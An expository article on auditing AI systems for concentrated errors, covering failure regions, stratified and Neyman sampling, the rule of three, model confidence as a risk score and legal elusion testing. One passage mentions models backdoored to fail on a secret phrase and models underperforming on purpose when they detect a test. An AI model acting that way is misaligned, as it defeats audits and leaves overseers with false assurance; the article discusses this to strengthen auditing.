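# Finding concentrated AI errors with stratified, importance-weighted and active testing

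## What a failure region is, and what an audit can be asked to do

An audit of an AI system compares some of its outputs with trusted verdicts to learn how often the system errs and on which inputs. The verdicts are usually the expensive part, since a radiologist has to read the film or a lawyer the contract. An auditor can therefore check only a small share of the outputs, and the choice of outputs determines which errors the audit can find. Almost any sample of reasonable size will reveal errors that are spread across all inputs, but it may miss errors concentrated in one small group of inputs, even when the average error rate looks excellent.

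The best-known case comes from chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in films from a public collection of 112,120. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random film with the condition above a random film without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist then reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The radiologist marked the test films for drains, and the AUC turned out to be 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Four-fifths of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already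 under treatment and hid the network's worse performance on untreated patients, whose condition can kill. The researchers call this hidden stratification, meaning that performance differs between subgroups that nobody has marked in the data.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight newer pretrained models on pneumothorax and found that they still relied on chest tubes as a shortcut. Overall AUCs were between 0.87 and 0.96. The hardest subgroup, small collapses with no visible tube, accounted for 138 of the 4,758 images. The fault is avoidable, though. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues report that a more comprehensively trained network performed well across several clinically meaningful pneumothorax subgroups.

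Language models provide a purer example. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems with variables and ran three models on roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. One problem asks how much fruit a farmer can harvest in a year, given the area, the yield and the months between harvests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, answering by majority vote over sixteen attempts, got 99.9% of the versions right. Nearly all of its failures were on versions that multiply 35 by 43. Only 150 of the problem's 81,000 versions include that multiplication, and the model got about half of those wrong.

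### Terms

The *pool* is the set of inputs or existing outputs from which the auditor chooses what to check. A *label* is a verdict on whether one output is right or wrong. Labels take effort to obtain, and the *budget* is the number the auditor can collect. *Uniform sampling* gives every member of the pool the same chance of being checked.

A *failure region* is a set of similar inputs on which the system errs far more often than elsewhere. The term comes from software testing, where *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a cluster of inputs that make a program fail, and describes it by its size and shape. Every input in such a region fails, so it needs no separate error rate. An AI system may get some of the region right, so we describe its region by its *mass*, which is its share of the pool, and by the error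 rate inside it. For the 35-by-43 problems, the mass is 0.19% and the error rate is about 50%. The region adds the product of the two, a little under a tenth of a percentage point, to the average error rate.

A *stratum* is one of the non-overlapping groups into which an auditor divides the pool before sampling. A *slice* is a subgroup on which someone measures performance separately, and slices may overlap. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* treats the two words as largely interchangeable, but the distinction is worth keeping because sampling calculations require groups that do not overlap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip-fracture detector, using subgroups that were slices in this sense. Some described where the bone had broken and others described how the break looked, so a fracture could be both "cervical" and "subtle". The detector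 caught 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, so an eighth of the fractures accounted for about seven of the twelve misses.

Strata follow the auditor's categories, and a failure region need not respect them. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 short patient descriptions and submitted each in sixteen variants to OpenAI's consumer health service. Where the correct answer was clear, the service chose the right level of urgency for 93% of semi-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. "Emergency" is a perfectly sensible stratum. Yet inside it, 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, against 5 of 32 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test with textbook emergencies such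 as stroke and anaphylaxis, none of 128 responses made that mistake. An auditor who knew only the emergency figure would have a poor idea of where the trouble lay. (All 32 asthma responses concern variants of one patient's story, so how far the region extends beyond that patient is an open question.)

Labels can have failure regions too. Auditors often save money by using a language model as the judge, and *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes one whose agreement with the reference preferences averaged above 0.8 over six subsets of a benchmark. On the subset that tests precise instruction-following, agreement was 0.377, largely because the judge preferred neither answer in 91 of 154 comparisons. The calculations below assume that every label is correct.

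### Estimation, detection, localisation

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) separates software testing that looks for faults from testing that predicts how reliable a program will be. In an AI audit, these tasks become *detection*, which means labelling at least one error from the failure region, and *estimation*, which means measuring the average error rate over the pool. Huang and colleagues treat the work after the first error is found as a separate problem, because one failing input does not show which others fail. This third task is *localisation*, which means collecting enough errors from the region to say which inputs it contains.

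For detection under uniform sampling there is an exact formula. A single draw lands on an error from the region with probability mass × error rate. It misses with probability one minus that, and n independent draws all miss with that probability raised to the power n. Hence

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − mass × error rate)^n

Chen and colleagues give the same expression for random testing, with the program's overall failure rate in place of the product. The expression assumes that the auditor may draw the same item twice, which hardly matters when the budget is a small fraction of the pool. By this expression, an auditor who labels 400 items chosen uniformly at random from the fruit-harvest problem has about a 32% chance of seeing even one of Gemini's failures. Kim and colleagues found the weak spot because they could run every version and have a program check the arithmetic.

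When an audit finds no errors, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean labels is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983 and applies it to safety benchmarks, where 299 clean tests are needed to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% risk of error. Medical researchers have used the rule for years to interpret drug trials in which nobody reported a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thorough the search for harm was. The same question applies to audits, because the true bound is twice as high if the labeller overlooks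 half of the errors.

The rule of three bounds the average error rate over the pool, but not how the errors are distributed. The errors it permits could be spread evenly, at one in every few hundred outputs, or they could make up every output of one rare kind.

### A running example

Suppose an auditor has a pool of 100,000 outputs and a budget of 400 labels. The pool contains a failure region of 500 outputs, a mass of 0.5%, on which the system is wrong 80% of the time. On the other 99,500 outputs it is wrong 1% of the time. The region holds 400 errors and the rest of the pool 995, so the average error rate is about 1.4%, of which the region contributes 0.4 points.

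With 400 uniform labels, the auditor can estimate the overall error rate tolerably well. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so the reported rate will usually fall between 0.3% and 2.5%. But the auditor can barely tell from this estimate whether the failure region exists. If the developers repaired the region completely, so that it erred no more than the rest, the average would fall from 1.4% to 1.0%, a change smaller than one standard error.

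Uniform sampling looks better for detection. Each draw has a 0.4% chance of hitting an error from the region, so an audit of 400 draws has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.996^400) of containing at least one such error. That alone does not make uniform sampling adequate.

The trouble is that the auditor does not know which error it is. The same 400 labels can be expected to turn up about four errors from the rest of the pool, the ordinary background of mistakes, and only 1.6 from the region. A typical audit therefore ends with five or six errors on the auditor's desk, one or two of which share a cause. Nothing marks them out. Seeing a pattern takes several errors of the same kind, and if five is a reasonable minimum (the number is a matter of judgement, and a very obvious pattern might need fewer), the chance of reaching it is about 2.4% by the Poisson approximation for rare events. A larger budget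 helps, though slowly:

| Uniform labels | Expected errors from the region | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more | Expected background errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% | under 0.01% | 1 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 80% | 2.4% | 4 |
| 750 | 3 | 95% | 18% | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | 8 | over 99.9% | 90% | 20 |

Five times the original budget makes localisation likely, in the sense that the sample will probably contain enough errors from the failure region. It will also contain two and a half times as many background errors, and labelling more uniformly sampled cases doesn't change that ratio. The auditor can change it only by using a different method to choose which cases to label.

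A clean audit is very unlikely in the running example, because background errors would almost certainly show up. Suppose instead that the system makes no errors outside the region. One audit in five will then find no errors, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the overall error rate. That bound is correct but weak, since in a pool of this size it allows 750 errors, nearly twice as many as the region holds. It also doesn't limit the error rate within the region, because the overall rate would be only 0.5% even if the system were wrong on all 500 of the region's outputs. Lowering the bound to the 0.4 percentage points that the region contributes takes about 750 labels with no errors. A 95% chance of detecting the region takes the same number of labels, because both results come from one equation solved for different unknowns.

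### What the auditor knows about the location

All of this assumed that the auditor had no idea where to look. In practice, auditors differ considerably in what they know, and the value of a cleverer sampling plan depends more on that knowledge than on the plan's mathematics.

Sometimes the location is *known*. If the auditor can pick out the 500 outputs, twenty labels spent there will yield about sixteen errors, and oversampling that stratum makes the problem easy. The remaining obstacle is that the stratum may contain too few items to test. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a content-moderation system on a fixed test set of 790 items and finds the highest rate of false alarms among items whose language is unknown. Only twelve harmless items fell into that group, and the system wrongly flagged two of them. The resulting 95% interval runs from 5% to 45%, which is too wide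 to show whether the group was worse than the others, and the test set could not be enlarged to narrow it.

More often the location is *suspected*. The auditor has a risk score, a number for each input that is supposed to rise with the chance of an error. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested such scores on prompts that a model had not failed in a handful of attempts. It ranked the prompts by score, then used many more attempts to find the hidden failures, the prompts on which the model could still fail. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for one model and 18.7% for another, where a random tenth would contain 10%. Ranking therefore helped, but about 75% of the hidden failures for the first model and 81% for the second were outside the top tenth.

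*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) separates errors on which a model is unsure from errors it makes with high confidence (*confident errors*). Its example of a confident error is an image classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with near certainty because its training data were skewed. If a risk score is built on the system's own confidence, a region full of confident errors gets a low score, so an auditor who follows the score will look there last.

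In other cases, the location is *unknown, but similar inputs fail together*. Software testing has long worked on this assumption. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) notes that the size and shape of the failing set are fixed but unknown before testing begins, and that failures form blocks or strips more often than isolated points. Language models can fail this way too. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), an audit of confidence scores on 572 prompts found a family of failures that nobody had anticipated, and that could be described simply as answers longer than 1,018 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A rule that selected answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picked out nearly the same number of prompts, 32 against 33, which strongly suggests a cap on output length.

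If failures cluster in this way, one error can help find others. Slice discovery tools rely on this when they search labelled errors for common features. But the search has to use the right notion of similarity. In the fruit-harvest problem, the failure persists when the farmer's name or the fruit changes, but disappears when 43 becomes 44. An auditor who tried neighbouring numbers would conclude that the first error was a fluke. Some guarantees can be proved without knowing the right notion of similarity, but most are modest.

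Finally, the location may be *deliberately hidden*. Someone may have trained the system to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears, so inputs that resemble a failing one but lack the phrase produce no errors. Or the system may behave differently under test. Kaur points out that models can underperform on purpose in evaluations they detect, which breaks the assumption of independent trials behind both the detection formula and the rule of three. If a model settles on a single policy once it detects a test, further tests mostly observe that same policy again. Four hundred clean labels would then bound the error rate under audit but not in ordinary use.

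## Stratified audits that oversample risky inputs

An auditor who suspects where a system fails can spend more of the labels there. Stratified sampling makes this possible without distorting the estimate of the average error rate. The auditor first divides the pool into strata and decides how many labels each one gets. Within each stratum, the auditor draws that many outputs uniformly at random, labels them and works out the error rate. The last step combines these rates, weighting each by the stratum's share of the pool:

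estimated error rate = sum over strata of (share of the pool × error rate among the stratum's labels)

Without weighting, an audit that oversamples risky outputs can greatly overstate the overall error rate. In the running example, suppose the auditor gives 300 of the 400 labels to a risky tier of 10,000 outputs, a tenth of the pool, and that this tier contains the whole failure region. The tier then has an error rate of 4.95% (400 errors from the region and 95 background errors), against 1% for the other 90,000 outputs. The audit will find about sixteen errors on average, and an auditor who divides sixteen by 400 will report an error rate of 4%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the pool gives 0.1 × 4.95% + 0.9 × 1%, which is the true 1.4%.

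The estimate is unbiased however the labels are divided among the strata, meaning that over many repeated audits it averages out at the true rate. Sampling within a stratum is uniform, so on average the labelled outputs have the stratum's true error rate, whether there are three of them or three hundred. The auditor then weights each stratum's rate by its size, which is known beforehand. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) write the same estimator by dividing each result by its chance of entering the sample. In the example, each label inside the tier stands for about 33 outputs and each label outside it for 900.

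The only requirement is that every stratum gets some labels. An auditor who skips the low-risk stratum has to assume an error rate for nine-tenths of the pool, and labeling more of the high-risk stratum won't correct that assumption if it is wrong.

### How many labels the risky tier should get

How the labels are divided among strata doesn't bias the estimate, but it does affect how much the estimate varies from one audit to the next. Each stratum adds W²p(1 − p)/n to the variance, where W is its share of the pool, p is its error rate, and n is its number of labels. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes the total variance by giving each stratum labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p).

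Suppose the auditor expects an error rate of 10% in the risky tier and 1% elsewhere. The standard deviations are then 0.30 and about 0.10. Multiplying each by the number of inputs gives 3,000 for the tier and about 9,000 for the rest, so the tier should get a quarter of the 400 labels, or about 100. Under proportional allocation it would get 40. The tier doesn't get even more because its standard deviation is only three times as high, although its error rate is ten times as high, and the rest of the pool is nine times as large.

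If the auditor's expectations are right, the standard error falls from 0.68 points under uniform sampling to 0.60. A uniform sample would need about 520 labels to match that, so the saving is useful but modest.

Neyman allocation can do worse than uniform sampling if the expectations are wrong. Fogliato and colleagues saw this when they estimated an image classifier's accuracy on a range of benchmark tasks. They used the classifier's confidence to form ten strata and to guess how much the results varied in each. On the photo collection Pascal VOC 2007, the classifier's high confidence suggested that the top stratum held almost no errors, so the allocation gave that stratum too few labels, even though its results varied considerably. On Stanford Cars, where the confidence was justified, Neyman allocation brought a large gain. They recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation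 only as an option when the confidence scores are well calibrated (that is, when answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time).

An auditor can also estimate the standard deviations while labelling. Calculating them directly from the labels so far is risky, because if the first twenty labels in a stratum are all clean, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no more labels. In the running example, with the failure region hidden in the low-risk stratum, the first twenty labels there would all be clean about three times in four. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an allocation based on Thompson sampling, which uses values drawn at random from those still plausible given the data. A stratum with only a few labels, all clean, can then still get more.

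### What oversampling does to detection

All of this concerns estimation. An auditor who mainly wants to find failures may give the high-risk tier 300 of the 400 labels, because failures are more likely there. Many risk-based designs give that tier at least as large a share.

If the region lies in the tier, each of the 300 draws has a 4% chance of hitting one of its errors, and the audit is practically certain to detect it. If the region lies outside, only 100 draws can reach it, each with a chance of 400 in 90,000, and the chance of detection drops to 36%. Uniform sampling offers 80% wherever the region is. Writing q for the probability that the region is in the tier, the 300-label design does better when

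q × 100% + (1 − q) × 36% > 80%

which requires q to exceed about 69%. The auditor has to be more than two-thirds sure of the location before this much oversampling pays off in detection. Smaller tilts demand less:

| Labels in the risky tier | Detection, region inside | Detection, region outside | Certainty needed to beat uniform sampling | Five or more errors from the region, if inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
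| 40 (proportional) | 80% | 80% | none | 2.4% |
| 100 (Neyman) | 98% | 74% | 25% | 37% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 59% | 51% | 90% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 36% | 69% | 99% |

Proportional allocation does not require certainty about where the failures are. Chen and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, it is the only allocation that outperforms uniform sampling regardless of their location. A tier drawn at random would contain the failure region about 10% of the time. Neyman allocation needs a risk score that raises this chance to 25%, and the 300-label design needs one that raises it to 69%. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the top-scoring tenth held at most a quarter of the hidden failures. If failure regions follow the same pattern, scores of that quality roughly justify 100 labels but fall far short of justifying 300.

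The best allocation is different when the goal is localisation. With 300 labels in the right tier, the auditor has a 99% chance of collecting five errors from the region, and would find about twelve, along with four background errors. An auditor who cares only about recognising the region should therefore concentrate the labels even on a weak hunch, since spreading them evenly almost never succeeds. However, concentrating them makes the auditor much more likely to see nothing of the region at all.

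Heavy oversampling also makes the estimate of the average error rate less precise. With 300 labels in the tier, its standard error rises from 0.6 points to 0.9 if the region is inside the tier and to 1.1 if it is outside. The estimate remains unbiased but becomes too noisy to be very useful.

### Model confidence as a risk score

The audit's success now depends on how the auditor draws the tier. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argued that dividing up a program's inputs for testing can be no better than the information used to divide them. A division that exposes every fault always exists, but nobody can draw it before finding the faults. Hamlet and Taylor compare drawing it afterwards to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it lands.

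The easiest information to get about an AI output is the system's own confidence. A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or by the figure it gives when asked how sure it is. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses AUROC, the ranking measure from the chest X-ray studies, to test how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence reached 0.74 and word probabilities 0.76. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 puts a little over a third of the errors in the riskiest tenth of the pool. Putting 69% of them there would take an AUROC of about 0.9.

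These figures are averages over every kind of error, and a failure region is only one kind. Its inputs tend to get similar scores and land in the same tier. Which tier that is depends on whether the model is unsure about that kind of input, and there are good reasons to expect that it often isn't.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) traces false answers to four causes. Three usually leave signs of uncertainty: too little knowledge or reasoning ability, too much randomness in generating the answer, and drifting from the material provided. The fourth, wrong knowledge, usually does not. A model that learned an outdated drug dose will give it as readily as a correct one, in answer to every question about that drug's dose. Wrong knowledge is therefore a likely source of failure regions made up of confident errors.

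*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases in which a model has the knowledge to answer correctly but still gives a wrong answer with high certainty. These errors recurred in different settings, so they were systematic, and existing remedies did little to reduce them. *HACK* (2025) also found that such errors are a consistent subset of model errors, and that they occur in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

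Most of a model's errors can also be confident ones. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, put 532 yes-or-no factual questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and asked it how likely each answer was to be correct. The model got 36% wrong. In 21% of all cases, more than half of its errors, it was wrong while stating a confidence of 0.8 or more. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, and GPT-5.2 made 80% of its wrong predictions at the highest confidence level. The confidence that smaller models state can be nearly useless for finding errors. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Classifiers that read the models'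 internal states were better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the same questions, with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, but an auditor needs access to the model's internals to use them.

Some models do much better. In the refusal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. An auditor could reasonably concentrate on the remaining 14.6%. But at the same rates, a pool of 100,000 would contain about 1,450 errors made at top confidence, which could include all 400 errors in the failure region.

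An auditor can't assume that a model's stated confidence is reliable, even if the model is new. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than this baseline. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. Nearly all its answers came with a confidence close to 25% or above 80%.

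The Brier score reflects both how well a model's confidence ranks its outputs and how well that confidence is calibrated. An auditor needs only good ranking to form the strata, but Neyman allocation also requires each stratum's error rate, which confidence gives accurately only if it is calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that several open models' confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was badly calibrated. With such a model, the auditor can use confidence to form the strata and then estimate each stratum's error rate from a small labelled sample.

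Okutomi also tested whether an auditor could use a model's sensitivity to small input changes instead of its confidence. The test fed the same questions, with slight random disturbances, into three open models and measured how far their internal states moved. Questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently got wrong did not clearly move the open models more than questions it had confidently got right. This evidence is indirect, because the errors came from one model and the measurements from others, but it suggests that some confident errors are stable and that scores based on fragility would miss them as well. Okutomi also ranked the eleven subject areas by how much the model gained from checking its own answers. An uncertainty score that needed no labels had essentially no correlation with that ranking (−0.07, with a very wide interval), while the measured error rate had a correlation of 0.85.

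Scores learned from past errors have a different weakness. A classifier trained on known failures gives high scores to inputs that resemble them and low scores to inputs from regions nobody has sampled. Reviewers then don't look at those regions, so the next round of training has no examples from them either. This problem is well documented in legal document review, where software learns continuously from reviewers' decisions and shows them the most promising documents next. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn that relevant documents may score poorly throughout the process, and they advise reviewers to sample low-ranked documents periodically. They add that well-designed tools mix random documents into the queue so that early decisions don't cause whole subjects to be overlooked.

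### Sampling the pile that looked safe

Lawyers have had to solve this problem because their opponents have good reason to worry about what is in the documents nobody read. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents the other has properly requested, which lawyers call responsive documents. Software may rank millions of documents by how likely they are to be responsive, and people then read the top of the ranking and set aside the rest. In an *elusion test*, reviewers check a random sample of the documents set aside to estimate what share is responsive. Those documents are the low-risk stratum, and each responsive one among them is an error.

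A low elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are responsive, is easy to misread when the discard pile is large. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a review of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive, discards 491,500. Lawyers sample 1,500 of the discards and find ten responsive documents, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Applied to all 491,500 discards, that rate means the review missed about 3,290 documents, a third of the responsive ones. Recall, the share of responsive documents that the review caught, is therefore about 67%. Because the sample contained only ten responsive documents, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from 41% to 83%.

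The law firm Sidley describes a real case, involving the company Deal Genius, in which a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained only two relevant ones. The court's special master, an expert appointed to supervise the exchange of documents, applied that 0.08% rate to a pile of about 660,000 and estimated that about 530 relevant documents had not been produced. The uncertainty is large here too, since two finds in 2,400 are consistent with a total of anywhere from about 70 to about 2,000. The special master still saw the result as a reason to consider further searches.

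In the running example, the heavily tilted audit puts only 100 labels in the low-risk stratum. Even if all 100 show no errors, the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 3% there, or 2,700 errors, nearly seven times as many as in the failure region. An elusion sample in the thousands can bound the error rate much more tightly.

Sampling only the discards misses errors among the documents that people did read. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, reports on a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. A team of 24 reviewers worked through 45,004 documents from an archive on opioid marketing, with software choosing what they read next. The elusion test found no responsive documents in the discard pile, which implied 100% recall. An expert then reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified them, and this review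 put recall at 64%. Reviewers had wrongly rejected many responsive documents, and the software had learned from those rejections. The expert also made some errors, and after seeing an AI tool's reasoning he changed his mind about ten documents he had first called not responsive.

The remedy is to sample every stratum. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a federal court in Illinois ordered the parties to check 500 documents classed as responsive, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. A lawyer who knew the subject was to judge all 3,000 in one batch, without knowing which pile each came from. The parties were then to estimate recall by multiplying each pile's rate by its size, as in the stratified formula. Two-thirds of the labels went to the documents the software ranked as least promising, the reverse of the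 300-label design. The court also told the parties to consider whether the missed documents were new and important, because a recall figure alone does not settle whether the review is adequate.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of specialists in electronic evidence, shows with invented figures how much this can change the result. In a review of five million documents, 250,000 are classed as responsive, people reject 750,000 and four million go unread. Sampling shows that 90% of the first group, 40% of the second and 2% of the third are responsive. An elusion test alone would put recall at 76%. Counting the errors in all three groups lowers it to 37%, mostly because of the 300,000 responsive documents that people had read and rejected. According to ACEDS, judges in litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and over insulin prices rejected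 validation by elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups. Relativity's widely used review software offers both kinds of check, and its *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends the one that samples all documents for users who are unsure.

Human review of AI output now uses similar designs. When a language model classifies documents, Ahmadia and colleagues suggest sending those with low model confidence to human reviewers. They also suggest checking a random sample of about 1,000 documents from the whole population before the model runs at full scale and, in most cases, validating again at the end. The low-confidence review misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Only the random samples give those errors the same chance of being found as any other.

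A confidence gate can look safer than it is without a random sample of the cases it lets through. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, built a gate for predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The system decided a case by itself only when its score left one plausible verdict, and sent the rest to a person. In a test on 1,000 cases, with scores based on word frequencies, the tuned gate sent 96.3% of the would-be errors to human review, compared with 72.1% for an untuned version. But the published figures imply that the tuned gate let through only about one case in six, so sending the same number of cases to review at random would have caught about 84% of the errors. Of the cases it let through, 3.2% were wrong. Saka could measure that rate because the true verdicts were on record. In ordinary use, someone would have to check a sample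 of those cases to estimate it.

### When some errors do more harm

A wrong answer about a drug overdose can kill someone, unlike one about a film's running time, so an auditor may want to estimate average harm instead of the average error rate, which counts every error equally. Neyman allocation still applies, with each stratum's standard deviation multiplied by the harm of an error there. Suppose an error in the risky tier does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere. With the same expected error rates as before, the tier's optimal share rises from 100 labels to about 308. The 300-label design, which was a poor way to estimate the error rate, is therefore nearly optimal for estimating average harm.

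Unequal harm also changes the detection calculation. If finding a failure region in the tier is worth ten times as much as finding one outside it, the 300-label design beats uniform sampling when the probability that the region is in the tier exceeds about 18%, compared with 69% when both finds are worth the same. The chance of missing a region outside the tier is no smaller than before, but the auditor has decided that such a miss matters less.

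Hamlet and Taylor are otherwise sceptical of dividing up inputs, but they make an exception for catastrophic failures. These may be so rare in ordinary use that nobody discovers them until it is too late, and they think the only way to tackle them is with a stratum built to look for them. Emergencies in the ChatGPT Health tests are a good candidate for such a stratum, since underrating an emergency is far worse than sending a healthy patient to hospital.

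Tiers based on harm also have a practical advantage over tiers based on predicted error, because the auditor can usually judge how much harm a wrong answer would do without knowing whether the answer is wrong or relying on the model's confidence. A confident error about an overdose still falls in the overdose stratum, which gets a large share of the labels, so the auditor has a fair chance of finding it.

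## What can be guaranteed when the location is unknown

An auditor who has no idea where the errors are still has to choose a sampling design. Software testers, who also don't know where a program's faults are before they test it, have debated this choice since the 1970s, and theorems have settled part of the debate.

### Partition testing and random testing

Partition testing divides the possible inputs into strata and tests at least one input from each, while random testing samples the inputs uniformly. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two by simulation and found that one test per stratum detected a failure only slightly more often than the same number of random tests. Their simulated programs had 25 or 50 strata. Each stratum had a 2% chance of failing on almost every input, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 5% of them. The small difference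 is surprising because partition testing reaches every feature of the program and these conditions seem to favour it. A 1979 textbook by Myers had called random testing probably the poorest method of all. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing is more efficient if dividing up the inputs takes more work than running seven extra tests.

Hamlet and Taylor found it counterintuitive that the best systematic method barely beat the worst one. To see what would change this result, they varied the number of bad strata in the simulation, how bad these were and how many tests each stratum received. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing under these changes. The figure fell to 77% when they made the failing strata small, so that random tests seldom landed in them while partition testing still sent a test to each. They concluded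 that partition testing improves on random testing only by putting extra tests where failures can occur.

Averages over simulated programs can hide bad cases. Chen and colleagues recount that Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically in 1991 that partition testing can be much better than random testing or many times worse. It does well when one stratum contains many of the failing inputs, and badly when the failing inputs lie in large strata that get few tests. Weyuker and Jeng also found that partition testing never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, if all strata are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu then worked out which other designs have this property.

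### The proportional-allocation theorem

Their theorem has the following premises:

- The strata do not overlap, and together they cover all the inputs.
- Each input either fails or doesn't, and the choice of tests has no effect on which ones fail.
- Within a stratum, the tester draws inputs uniformly and independently, and may draw the same input twice.
- Both designs use the same total number of tests.
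- The measure of success is the chance of at least one failure.
- The tester knows nothing about where the failing inputs lie.

Under these premises, a partition design detects failures at least as well as random testing for every possible set of failing inputs if and only if it uses proportional allocation, which samples all strata at the same rate.

The "if" half holds because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Random testing misses every failure with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the overall failure rate and n is the number of tests. Here 1 − p is the arithmetic mean of the strata's success rates, weighted by size. For a proportional design, the weighted geometric mean of those rates replaces 1 − p in the formula, so the design is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. The two probabilities are equal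 only when every stratum has the same failure rate.

For the "only if" half, any design for a large pool that departs from proportional allocation by more than rounding must sample some stratum at a lower rate than random testing would. If the only failing input is in that stratum, random testing is more likely to find it.

In the two-tier pool from the stratified audits, proportional allocation puts 40 labels in the risky tier and 360 elsewhere. When only the region's errors count as failures, the audit has an 80.5% chance of detecting the region if it lies in the risky tier and a 79.9% chance if it lies outside. Uniform sampling has a 79.9% chance in both cases. The guarantee holds, but the gain over uniform sampling is at most 0.6 percentage points.

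Finer strata can raise the chance of detection further. Suppose the auditor divides the 100,000 outputs into 400 strata of 250 and labels one output from each. If the failure region happens to fill exactly two strata, each of the two labels there has an 80% chance of finding an error, and the audit detects the region 96% of the time. If the region's 400 errors are spread evenly across ten strata, detection falls to about 83%. If each error is in a different stratum, detection falls to about 80%, the same as with 400 labels chosen at random. Chen and colleagues summarise an experiment with errors planted in published programs, in which this one-test-per-stratum design improved on random testing by 7.5% on average and 27% at best. The smallest improvement was statistically insignificant.

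The guarantee covers detection but not localisation. Under proportional allocation, the expected number of failures in the sample is the same as under uniform sampling, however the auditor draws the strata. In the running example, the auditor should still expect only 1.6 errors from the region, too few to recognise a pattern. Boland, Singh and Cukic (2002), in *Stochastic orders in partition and random testing of software*, argue that the number of faults found is often a more useful measure than detection, and derive conditions under which partition testing tends to find more faults.

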